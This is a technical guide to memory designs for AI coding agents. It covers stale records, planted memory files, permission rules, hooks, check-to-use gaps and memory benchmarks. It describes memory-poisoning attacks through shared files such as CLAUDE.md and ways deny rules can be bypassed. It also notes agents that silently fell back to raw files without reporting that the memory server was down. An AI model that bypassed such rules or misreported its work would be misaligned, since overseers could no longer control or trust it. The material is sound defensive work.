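Peng and colleagues tested this on 150 coding cases with GPT-5.6 Sol as the planner. The agent had to act in 125 cases and stop in the other 25. Each corrupted case had one wrong record.

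| Condition | Correct and safe overall | Required actions completed | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct record | 80.7% | 76.8% | 0% |
| Corrupted record | 38.7% | 27.2% | 42.7% |
| Record removed | 45.3% | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Corrupted record, approval prompt | 36.0% | 23.2% | 0% |
| Corrupted record, approval prompt with the agent's reason | 40.7% | 29.6% | 0% |
| Corrupted record, StateWise | 93.3% | 92.8% | 0% |

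One wrong record caused unsafe actions in 42.7% of cases. Deleting the record made the agent safer but didn't restore much of its ability to do the job, because the agent then lacked a fact it needed. Approval prompts prevented every unsafe action but left most of the work undone.

StateWise did better with a corrupted record than the ordinary agent did with a correct one, so repairing the record can't explain all of the gain. StateWise also received fresh observations, answers from a simulated developer and another chance to plan, any of which could have helped with problems unrelated to the wrong record.

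#### Why a reminder to check was not enough

A simpler alternative is to prompt the agent to inspect the workspace and update what it knows before acting. The agent then performed an update in 105 of 150 cases, but only 42.0% of all outcomes were correct and 15.3% involved an unsafe action. The agent had to choose what to inspect, and agents with a limited number of checks went wrong at that same step in Nakayashiki's tests. StateWise scored 88.7% in a comparison with other methods on a second set of 150 cases.

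When Peng and colleagues removed the step that checks records, the share of correct outcomes fell by 78.7 percentage points, below that of the agent without StateWise. The system completed none of the required actions and was correct only in cases where it should have stopped. Stopping when a record is unresolved is therefore useful only if the agent can resolve records. Before adopting this rule, a builder should make sure the agent can look up the status of every system it may change.

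The corrections also lasted. Peng and colleagues ran 32 sequences of four tasks, clearing the conversation and the workspace after each task and keeping only the memory. The agent completed 92.7% of the later tasks correctly and safely when StateWise had repaired the corrupted record in the first task, compared with 1.0% when the record was left corrupted.

#### Costs and limits

Peng and colleagues define measures for the model calls, tokens and questions to the developer that the method requires, but report no values. The number of calls grows with the number of candidate records, because each test needs at least one more plan. Removing text near the top of a prompt also breaks the cache, so the text has to be processed again. With a 20,000-token prompt on Claude Opus 5.5, that would cost about $0.08 per test, or $0.48 for six records, before any checks. This is acceptable before a database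 reset but too expensive before every file edit.

Testing records one at a time could miss a fact that is stored twice. If both the index and a topic file say that db-2 is for tests, removing either one leaves the other, and the agent may propose the same reset. Neither record then appears decision-critical. Peng and colleagues tested only cases with one defective record and leave interacting records to future work. Until someone studies this, a builder should test all records about the same system by removing them together.

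StateWise also needs structured information about each record, such as its type, scope, time and source, as well as a description of which tools can check it. A log or a free-text note may contain none of this. No unsafe actions occurred in 150 cases, which is encouraging, but by the calculation used earlier for staleness tests, the true rate could still be about 2%. The cases were also constructed, and a real developer may answer late or wrongly.

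### Memory files that someone else can change

A memory can also be wrong because someone planted it. In a shared project, anyone whose changes the team accepts can edit files such as CLAUDE.md. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, October 2026) tested whether a memory file with harmful guidance leads agents to write insecure code, using 36 tasks in C and C++ that covered 12 kinds of security weakness. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, OpenCode with a Qwen model, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model each completed every task without a memory file and with each of two harmful versions of the file.

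The share of secure results changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern across agents or versions. The largest change was three tasks, and the study could not distinguish changes of fewer than six tasks from chance. In 30 of 204 comparisons, only one of the two results was secure. The result with the harmful file was the secure one in exactly half of those 30, as random variation would produce.

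This doesn't show that such files are harmless. Each agent tried each task only once per condition, and the security tests checked only for the weakness that the file targeted. The study also didn't cover commands that delete data or reveal passwords.

Reviewers can't rely on an agent's final message to mention the file. Claude Code named it in about two thirds of its final messages, while OpenCode mentioned it mostly in its reasoning, which a developer may never read. In 18 sessions the reasoning described the file as an attack, but the final message named it in only four of them, and some still produced insecure code. Between 80% and 92% of results passed the ordinary tests, with or without the file, so passing those tests doesn't mean the code is secure. Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend reviewing memory files as carefully as code and running security tests on what agents write.

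A team that keeps db-2's status in a shared file should apply the same review to any line that grants permission. Changing "ask before resetting db-2" to "anyone may reset db-2" takes only a few words but could matter more than a large code change.

### Enforcing limits outside the model

A note in memory works only if the model follows it, so a limit that must always hold has to be in software that can block the action. Anthropic explains that Claude Code itself enforces permission rules, and that instructions in a prompt or CLAUDE.md don't change what it allows.

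A deny rule blocks an action, an ask rule requires confirmation, and an allow rule lets the action run without a prompt. Claude Code checks them in that order and applies the first match, so an allow rule can't create an exception to a deny rule.

The table shows how each kind of protection could apply to db-2.

| Protection | What it does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Note in memory | Tells the agent not to reset production databases | The agent may not follow it, or the note may be outdated |
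| Deny or ask rule | Blocks the usual reset command or asks for confirmation | The same program started in another way |
| Hook | Runs a script that can refuse the command | Tools that the hook doesn't cover, and errors in the script |
| Sandbox | Blocks access to files or network addresses | Anything it permits |
| Restricted database account | Makes the database itself refuse the reset | Other accounts that the agent can use |

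Rules for shell commands compare text, so a rule that denies a reset command also blocks it inside a longer combined command. The rule doesn't block the command if the agent starts the program by its full path or through another shell. Anthropic therefore says such a rule isn't a security boundary around the program. The mode that skips permission prompts should be used only in an isolated environment where the agent can't do damage.

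A hook is a script that the harness runs at a fixed point. Claude Code's PreToolUse hook receives a command before it runs and can block it regardless of the model's output. Anthropic's example is a script that blocks commands that delete whole folders. A hook for db-2 could look up the database's current role and block the reset unless the role is still "test".

The script should not use a fixed list of production databases. A list written on day 1 would leave out db-2, so the hook would allow the reset on day 31. Any rule that contains facts about a system can become outdated, just as a memory can.

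This also applies to saved approvals. If a developer approves a shell command and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code stores an allow rule that applies to future sessions anywhere in the repository. A developer who did this for the db-2 reset on day 1 would not have been prompted on day 31. Correcting the note about db-2 wouldn't remove the rule, but adding an ask rule for the same command would restore the prompt, because Claude Code checks ask rules first.

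The most reliable protection is to limit the agent's rights in the database itself. The agent can use one account that can read but not delete production data, and another with full rights on test databases. When db-2 becomes production, the team has to change the agent's rights at the same time, preferably in the same script that changes the database's role. The database will then reject the reset even if every memory is wrong. Antipov similarly suggests separate test databases, read-only access by default, and confirmation before commands that delete data or change its structure.

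Confirmation is a weaker safeguard than it appears in the StateWise results, where a simulated developer answered every prompt. Peng and colleagues cite research showing that repeated confirmations can lead people to approve routinely. The person may also hold the same outdated belief as the agent. A developer who remembers day 1 has no reason to refuse the prompt "Reset db-2?", but would have one if the prompt were "Reset db-2? Role: production. Connected applications: 3".

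### Why a check can go out of date

Even a correct check describes the system only at the moment it runs. Suppose the agent confirms at 10:40 that db-2 is a test database, the team puts it into production at 10:41, and the agent resets it at 10:42. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 tasks in which an agent had to make at least two tool calls, such as reading a calendar and then changing it. In 56 of them, a change between the calls could have invalidated what the agent had read. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes later research that found the same weakness in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change after the agent has planned its next click.

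Rewriting the users' requests to discourage such plans only reduced the number of risky plans from 55 to 53. Automatic detection, which relied on descriptions of the tools, found at most 25% of risky sequences. Combining the check and the action in one tool worked better, cutting the average time between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 because the model no longer had to read the first result before making the second call. Lilienthal and Hong used GPT-4o, and the delay would differ with another model.

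Combining all the methods reduced the share of completed runs with the weakness from 12% to 8%, so a shorter gap lowers the risk but doesn't remove every unsafe sequence.

For accidental changes, the length of the gap determines how much this matters. If a database changes its role at random, on average once every 30 days, the chance of a change during a gap of length $t$ is

$$1-e^{-t/30\text{ days}}.$$

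| Time between learning the fact and acting | Chance that the role changed |
|---|---|
| 1.7 seconds | About 1 in 1.5 million |
| 20 minutes | About 1 in 2,200 |
| 1 day | 3% |
| 30 days | 63% |

The rate is invented, but the comparison shows why a fresh check is so valuable even though it isn't perfect. It also shows that a check can go out of date while the agent waits for approval. If the agent checks db-2 and then waits 20 minutes for a developer to confirm, it should check again after the confirmation. The comparison doesn't cover an attacker who can choose when to make the change, because even a second may be enough.

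The safest arrangement is a conditional action, in which the system resets db-2 only if its role is still "test" and blocks changes to the role until the reset finishes. If the database service doesn't offer this, a builder can write one tool that locks the role, checks it, resets the database and releases the lock. The agent should have no other way to reset a database.

### A procedure for db-2

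The full procedure would slow down ordinary work, so the agent should first classify the action by how easily someone could undo it.

| Action | How to undo it | What the agent should do first |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file or query a database | Nothing to undo | Proceed |
| Edit a file under version control | Restore the earlier version | Compare the memory with the current code, then run the tests |
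| Deploy a new version | Redeploy the old one; some effects remain | Confirm the target and prepare the rollback |
| Delete live data, reset a database or send a payment | Only from a backup, or not at all | Follow every step below |

The following procedure combines StateWise's approach with enforced limits and a check when the agent acts. No study has tested it as a whole. The example starts on day 31, when a user asks the agent to clean up the test data.

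1. **State the exact action.** "Clean up" could mean deleting a few rows or resetting a whole database. The agent should name the command and its target. A reset of db-2 belongs in the last row of the table.

2. **List what the action depends on.** The reset assumes that db-2 holds only test data, that the user may reset it, that nothing else is using it and that a backup exists. For each assumption, the agent should name the memory behind it or mark it as a guess. It should also search for other memories about db-2, including under informal names.

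3. **Look for evidence in the live system.** The agent should look up db-2's role, the applications connected to it and a sample of its tables. It should use more than one of these, because the team may have forgotten to update the role.

4. **Ask about anything that no system records.** The agent can see which applications use db-2 but not whether the user is allowed to delete the data. The question should include what the agent has found, so that the person doesn't have to answer from memory.

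5. **Stop if an assumption is false or can't be confirmed.** Here the agent finds that db-2 is in production. It should leave the database alone, report what it found and ask where the test data is now. If the lookup fails or gives conflicting answers, it should also stop. A lack of evidence that db-2 is in production doesn't confirm that it is safe to reset.

6. **Choose the mildest action that does the job.** If db-2 had still been a test database, the agent could have deleted only the old test rows or made a copy before the reset. Many tools also offer a dry run, which lists the changes without making them.

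7. **Check again as part of the action.** The reset tool should read the role itself and refuse unless it is "test". It should receive db-2's permanent ID as well as its name, in case someone has given the name to another database.

8. **Correct what was wrong.** The agent should update the topic file and the index line, search for notes that depended on them, and report any saved approval for resetting db-2 so that a developer can remove it. It should add the evidence and the decision to the audit record, even though it didn't carry out the reset.

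The program should enforce as many of these checks as it can. The agent can describe the action and gather evidence, but the reset tool should not run if a required lookup is missing or has failed. To test the procedure, a builder can create a harmless database, tell the agent that it is for tests, change the database's role to production and then ask for a reset. In one run, the agent should ignore every instruction and call the tool directly, to test whether the tool still blocks the reset.

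## Matching a design to a deployment

Few studies compare these designs on the same tasks, and the ones that do rank them differently. The ranking changes with the kind of question, the text stored in memory, and the model that reads it. The most useful test for a builder is therefore the one closest to the planned deployment.

### Studies that compare designs directly

#### Questions about buildings

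*IFCMemoryBench* (Du, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that answer questions about construction projects. The agents could query a digital model of the building, but each of the 143 questions also depended on something a user had said in earlier sessions, such as a correction to the room schedule. There were about 28 earlier sessions per question. The agents all ran on Grok-4.3 and differed only in their memory.

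| Memory | Correct answers | 95% interval | Key facts retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0–2.6% | – |
| Markdown file | 17.6% | 12.2–24.7% | 24.6% |
| Graph (Graphiti) | 21.0% | 15.1–28.4% | 27.3% |
| Markdown file with citations | 24.5% | 18.2–32.1% | 43.4% |
| Vector store (Mem0) | 32.4% | 25.2–40.5% | 49.3% |

The citations pointed to the original messages, which the agent could search. With the citations, the file supplied the key facts much more often, but correct answers rose by only 7 points, which could be due to chance.

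Mem0's lead depended on the setup. When the memories stored only the users' messages, the cited file scored 54.4%, Mem0 52.4% and the graph 42.7%. The file also came first when Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Grok as the model reading the same stored memories. Gemini queried Mem0 8.1 times per task, compared with Grok's 1.7.

Putting all the users' messages in the prompt gave 83.2%, but adding the assistant's final answers cut this to 44.1%. Du and colleagues had planted the needed facts only in users' messages, so discarding everything else helps on this benchmark. But a coding agent's tool results often contain facts worth keeping. The finding most likely to hold elsewhere is that the same memory can rank first or second depending on the agent that reads it.

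#### Typed records of project decisions

In *Ontology-Grounded Project Memory for Coding Agents*, Adam (2026) tested MOOSEDev, a system from Adam's own company. MOOSEDev stores each decision, constraint or lesson as a record of a declared type, with links such as "supersedes". Adam compared it with Mem0 and with searchable documentation files, using the documentation of an open-source developer tool. Scores run from 0 to 1.

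| Question | Typed records | Mem0 | Flat files |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every matching record | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Establish that no such record exists | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Follow which decision replaced which | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

A search that returns the ten best matches can't list 122 records or show that no records match. Typed records could do both, although listing the 122 records took 78,000 to 167,000 tokens. Content alone doesn't explain the gap, because when Adam flattened the same records into plain text and searched them by keyword, the overlap with the correct set fell from 0.90 to 0.34.

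Typed records and Mem0 tied on ordinary questions. Typed records covered 0.82 of the relevant information and Mem0 between 0.67 and 0.90, with similar token use. They also tied on lists of two items and on the one reversed decision Adam tested on both. The advantage of typed records therefore matters to a team that needs complete lists, but much less to an agent looking for one fact. It also depends on someone recording the types and links correctly. Adam found that without them, the graph did no better than free text.

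#### Twelve systems on five workloads

*Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 memory systems with two simpler methods: sending the full history and searching unedited text by similarity. No system was best on every test. Zep, a graph memory that dates its facts, had the highest judged accuracy on LongMemEval, at 48.0%. MemOS had the most exact matches on LoCoMo, though only 11.5% of its answers matched. On database tasks in which each step depends on earlier ones, sending the full history gave the most exact matches (48.2%), while MemoChat, which stores topic summaries with the original turns, completed the most tasks (55.4%). Two of the paper's authors also worked on MemOS.

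Zep did best on questions about facts that had changed. The exact answer appeared in 44.4% of its responses, compared with 20.0% for both simpler methods and 15.6% for Mem0. But Zep took 155 seconds per question, including the time to build the memory, while LightMem took 3.7 seconds.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a different result on changed facts in *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* They compared plain retrieval of the original messages with six systems that rewrite conversations into memories. On LongMemEval's questions about updated facts, plain retrieval scored 88.9% and the best of the six systems scored 79.2%. Zep was not among the six, and the two studies used different models and scoring rules, so it remains unclear whether a graph helps with changing facts.

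Across all LongMemEval questions, plain retrieval scored 78.0% and LightMem, the best rewriting system, scored 64.0%. With an older embedding model, plain retrieval scored 63.2%. A builder who reads that a memory product beats plain retrieval should check which embedding model the comparison used.

The pattern also appears outside conversation. *Recall or Recheck?* (2026) tests agents on mobile apps, where the strongest agent completed 56.3% of tasks with plain retrieval and 57.5% with the best memory system. MemOS stored 98% of the records needed for the tasks, but the agent retrieved only 18%.

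None of these studies tested a capped index like MEMORY.md. The closest is Du and colleagues' Markdown file, which loaded in full. Nobody has shown that a capped index produces better answers, so the case for one depends on its cost and on how easily people can inspect it.

### The designs side by side

| | Append-only history | Capped layered memory | Vector retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Poor: the history outgrows the context window, and compaction drops details | Good: the index has a limit, though topic files accumulate | Good in the prompt: the number of results is fixed, but a larger store can hide the right one |
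| Staleness | Mixed: the latest version is there, along with every earlier one | Mixed: one version avoids contradictions, but an uncorrected line misleads every session | Poor by default: similarity doesn't separate current facts from old ones |
| Cost per turn | Low at first, then high: the model rereads a growing history | Low: the index is short and stays in the cache | Low to read: results are short, but extraction can cost more than all the reading |
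| Verification | Mixed: the agent can find the original statement, but it may no longer be true | Mixed: a note has room for a source and a way to check it, if the agent writes them | Mixed: metadata can name the source, but short extracted facts often lose their conditions |
| Auditability | Good: every record survives until someone deletes it | Poor without version control: edits remove the earlier text | Poor without a search log: later searches may return different results |

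### Five deployments

#### A short one-off task

The agent needs only the current session's history. Rereading a short history uses few tokens, and the database results above suggest that a full record of earlier steps helps when later steps depend on them. Memories from earlier sessions may not help at all. In *MemDev-Bench*, four of the five memory systems brought no gain on tasks the agent could usually solve without them.

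If a follow-up task comes up, though, the agent has to rediscover everything. Recurring tasks in one project, or a single task with several compactions, would justify the repository design described below. Keeping transcripts for a few weeks makes it possible to adopt that design later.

#### A personal assistant used for months

An assistant like this works best with a searchable store of original messages and a short profile that always loads. The profile holds lasting facts, such as that the user is vegetarian, because a search based on a question about dinner may not find the message from last spring that mentioned it. The original messages preserve the dates and details that extraction tends to lose. AAIF points out that choosing Python for one prototype doesn't establish a lasting preference, so the assistant should add to the profile only what the user has stated as a general rule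 or confirmed.

Privacy is a serious objection to keeping every message, because after a few months the messages cover the user's health, money and family. If the provider can't justify keeping so much, it should store extracted facts with dates and short quotations instead.

Wrong answers about things the user never mentioned are another reason to reconsider the design. Zhou, Wang and colleagues tested systems on questions with no answer in the history. The best rewriting system scored 76.7% on LongMemEval, compared with 70.0% for plain retrieval. On a second benchmark, BEAM, the scores were 76.2% and 61.2%.

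#### A coding agent in one repository

A capped index, version-controlled topic files and a searchable log of past sessions suit daily work here. Mem0, which sells a different design, concedes in *Your AI Agent's Memory Is Just a File. That's the Problem* that a Markdown file is fine for one developer with one coding agent and 50 facts. Letta (2025), another memory vendor, says agents use file tools well largely because developers train them on coding tasks.

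The design relies on the agent to correct its own notes, and one bad line affects every session. A team should switch to typed records if it often needs complete lists, such as every decision that affects a component. It should consider vector search if developers describe the same things in different words and text search keeps missing them.

#### An agent operating production systems

In production, an agent should rely on memory for how the systems work and on live lookups for their current state. Its notes can include how to find db-2's role, but shouldn't include the role itself. The agent also needs an append-only log of its actions, a small set of human-reviewed procedures, and tools that enforce the checks described in the previous section. AAIF recommends storing the state of an unfinished run separately, because a pending approval matters only until that run ends.

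This arrangement can fail during an outage, because the service that handles the lookup may be down too, and an agent that refuses to act lets the outage continue. The team should decide in advance which reversible actions the agent may take without a lookup, and leave the rest to a person. An agent that can only read, or that works on disposable copies, can use the simpler repository design, since a wrong memory would mostly waste time.

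#### Search over a large and varied archive

An archive with many authors needs both text search and vector search, over unedited passages labelled with their source, date and version. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example of why text search alone may fail. A user asks about an outage caused by "stale ownership data", but the record reads "the on-call mapping lagged the transfer", which shares almost no words with the user's description.

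A combined index can expose documents to people who aren't allowed to open them, and it needs updating whenever a document or a permission changes. Jarmak suggests running the same query from two accounts with different access. If both get the same results, the index is bypassing the permissions.

If most queries in the log are for exact strings, such as error codes and file names, plain text search is enough. If people ask about relationships, such as which services depend on a library whose owner has changed, a graph may be worth maintaining for that part of the archive.

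### A repository agent in numbers

Suppose a repository agent has 40 durable facts, 2,000 past sessions and 30 turns a day.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, past sessions, turns per day | 40; 2,000; 30 | Set for the example |
| Sessions per day | 3, with 10 turns each | Assumed |
| New text per turn | 1,500 tokens | Assumed, within the range Park and colleagues measured |
| Average context | 20,000 tokens | Estimated from the fixed prompt, index and half a session |
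| Index line | 30 tokens per fact | Assumed |
| Topic file | 300 tokens per fact | Assumed |
| Archive search | 2,000 tokens of results | Assumed |
| Output per memory call | 100 tokens, or 200 for an edit | Assumed |
| Prices | Claude Opus 5.5, five-minute cache | Anthropic's rates |
| Cache | Warm within a session, expired between sessions | Assumed |

The index comes to 1,200 tokens, about a fifth of Claude Code's limit. The archive comes to 30 million tokens, or roughly 120 MB of text. That is 30 times what a million-token context window can hold, but ordinary text search can handle it.

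The next table gives the daily cost of memory, assuming that reading and editing notes takes calls in addition to the 30 turns.

| Memory work | Amount per day | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Loading the index | 3 cache writes and 27 cached reads | $0.024 |
| Opening topic files | 3 (assumed) | $0.024 |
| Searching the archive | 2 (assumed) | $0.033 |
| Correcting a fact | 1, with edits to the note and the index (assumed) | $0.018 |
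| Total | | $0.10 |

By the earlier formula, the input for the 30 turns costs about $0.53 without memory, so memory adds roughly a fifth to that. Loading all 40 topic files in every session would cost $0.24 a day, compared with $0.05 for the index and three file openings. The 19-cent saving hardly matters. At this size, the better reason for an index is that the full notes would take up about 48 KB, nearly twice what Claude Code loads from MEMORY.md.

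Loading past sessions costs much more. The latest 20, only 1% of the archive, would add 300,000 tokens to every call and cost $6.12 a day. Extracting facts from all 2,000 sessions would cost about $13 at the batched rate that Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit measured, or about $1,050 at Sharma and Lall's rate for one model call per message.

### How the log, index and archive search work together

In this combination, the log is the permanent record and everything else comes from it.

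1. The harness saves each session under an ID and never edits it. *Memory for coding agents* shows a simple version, with one file per session and the session's ID in the file name. Its search covers opening messages by default and can look inside every step, more slowly.

2. When the agent learns a lasting fact, it writes a topic file and an index line. The topic file includes the session ID, the date and how to check the fact.

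3. Each new session loads only the index, and the agent opens notes as needed.

4. The agent searches the archive when the notes don't cover a question, such as whether anyone has already tried to upgrade a library. It treats the results as history and checks them against the current code.

5. If the notes become unreliable or their format changes, a program rebuilds them from the log.

Jarmak recommends rebuilding notes because repeated rewriting loses details that later versions can't recover. Jarmak uses rebuilding in their own system but has no comparative evidence that it outperforms updating notes in place.

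Current code matters in step 4 because an old session may contain a function that has since changed. Jarmak describes a small test by Weng and colleagues in which two models received code examples from an earlier version of a project. One model wrote code that didn't fit the current version in 15 of 17 cases, and the other did so in 13. Neither model made this mistake when given current examples. Search results should therefore include the commit they came from.

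#### What the combination adds in upkeep

A correction now has to update both the note and the search index, and a deletion has to remove every copy, including those in the index and any cache. The log also needs access controls and a retention period.

Someone also has to review the facts. If each of the 40 facts changes about once a year and the agent misses every change, about 3 will be wrong after a month and 16 after six months. Assuming a minute per fact, a monthly review takes 40 minutes. The memory calls cost about $2 for a month of 21 working days, so the reviewer's time makes up most of the cost of this memory.

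### Whether to wait before adding vector search

Jarmak argues for starting with a database and text search, and adding vector search only when recorded queries show that differences in wording repeatedly cause misses. A vector index requires an embedding model, a rule for dividing text into passages, and another copy of the data to update, protect and delete. Text search is also easier to diagnose, because an operator can see which words matched. Jarmak describes the evidence for this position as contested and drawn mostly from practice.

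*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental support. It compared vector search with grep, which finds exact text patterns, on 116 LongMemEval questions. When the harness put the results directly into the conversation, grep scored 1.7 to 23.3 points higher in all ten combinations of model and harness. When the harness saved the results to a file for the agent to open, vector search scored higher in five of the ten.

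The questions often depended on exact names and dates, which favours grep. Results also varied widely between experiments. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and grep scored 76.7% in one experiment and 94.0% on the same questions in another, so the smaller differences in score are unreliable.

The main problem with waiting is that nobody may notice the failures. An agent that finds nothing can carry on without the missing evidence, and a user may rephrase the question. Jarmak acknowledges both problems. A team that waits may also give up accuracy in the meantime, since Zhou, Wang and colleagues got their best result from vector search over unedited messages.

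A team can try vector search without committing to it. *Agent memory as a file format* describes a package of Markdown pages with an optional vector index in a separate file. A builder can delete and rebuild such an index without changing the pages.

For the repository agent, it is reasonable to wait before adding a second kind of search if the builder measures search misses from the first day. A varied archive should start with both kinds, because differences in wording are likely from the beginning.

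The builder can measure misses by writing 50 real questions for which the right session is known, half using exact names and half using different words. Jarmak advises writing the questions before comparing any systems, so that nobody picks examples that favour one of them. Suppose text search finds the right session for 38 questions. Adding vector search, with the total number of results kept the same, finds 9 more and loses 1. If the two setups were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time, so this would be fair evidence for adding vector search.

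### Acceptance criteria for launch

The pass marks below are starting points for the repository agent, not research findings. An agent with access to production needs stricter ones.

| Requirement | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| The index stays within its limit | Add an entry beyond the limit, then start a new session | The agent gets an error at the write, and every important line loads |
| Search finds past work | Run the 50 questions with known answers | The right session is in the top ten for at least 45 |
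| The agent uses current facts | Test 30 changed and 30 unchanged facts in new sessions | No harmful action, and at least 57 correct responses |
| Memory helps overall | Run 50 typical tasks three times with memory and three times without | More rescued runs than harmed runs, with every harmed run explained |
| Tools block dangerous actions | Call the reset tool with a production target, a failed lookup and no lookup | The tool refuses every time, whatever the agent says |
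| Reviewers can trace actions | Give an uninvolved person five past actions and the log | The person identifies what the model read in all five |
| Deletion reaches every copy | Plant a unique phrase, let the agent store it, then delete it | No search, note, saved version or cache returns it |
| Permissions hold | Run the same searches from two accounts with different access | Neither account receives text it can't open directly |
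| Costs match the estimate | Record token use for a week | The daily cost is within 25% of the estimate |
| Someone maintains the memory | Name an owner and hold the first review | The owner can correct a fact, restore an old version and turn memory off |

The test log should also record whether the memory tool ran. Adam nearly published a false result because the memory server was down and the agents had searched the raw files instead without reporting it.

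The builder should also decide before launch when to remove the memory. In Adam's trial on two production codebases, the company will retire the system if developers get fewer than four useful answers per project per month, counting only answers that cite a record. In the first 21 days, Adam counted 71 useful answers and 38 misses, and 35 of the misses came from the project with less recorded history.
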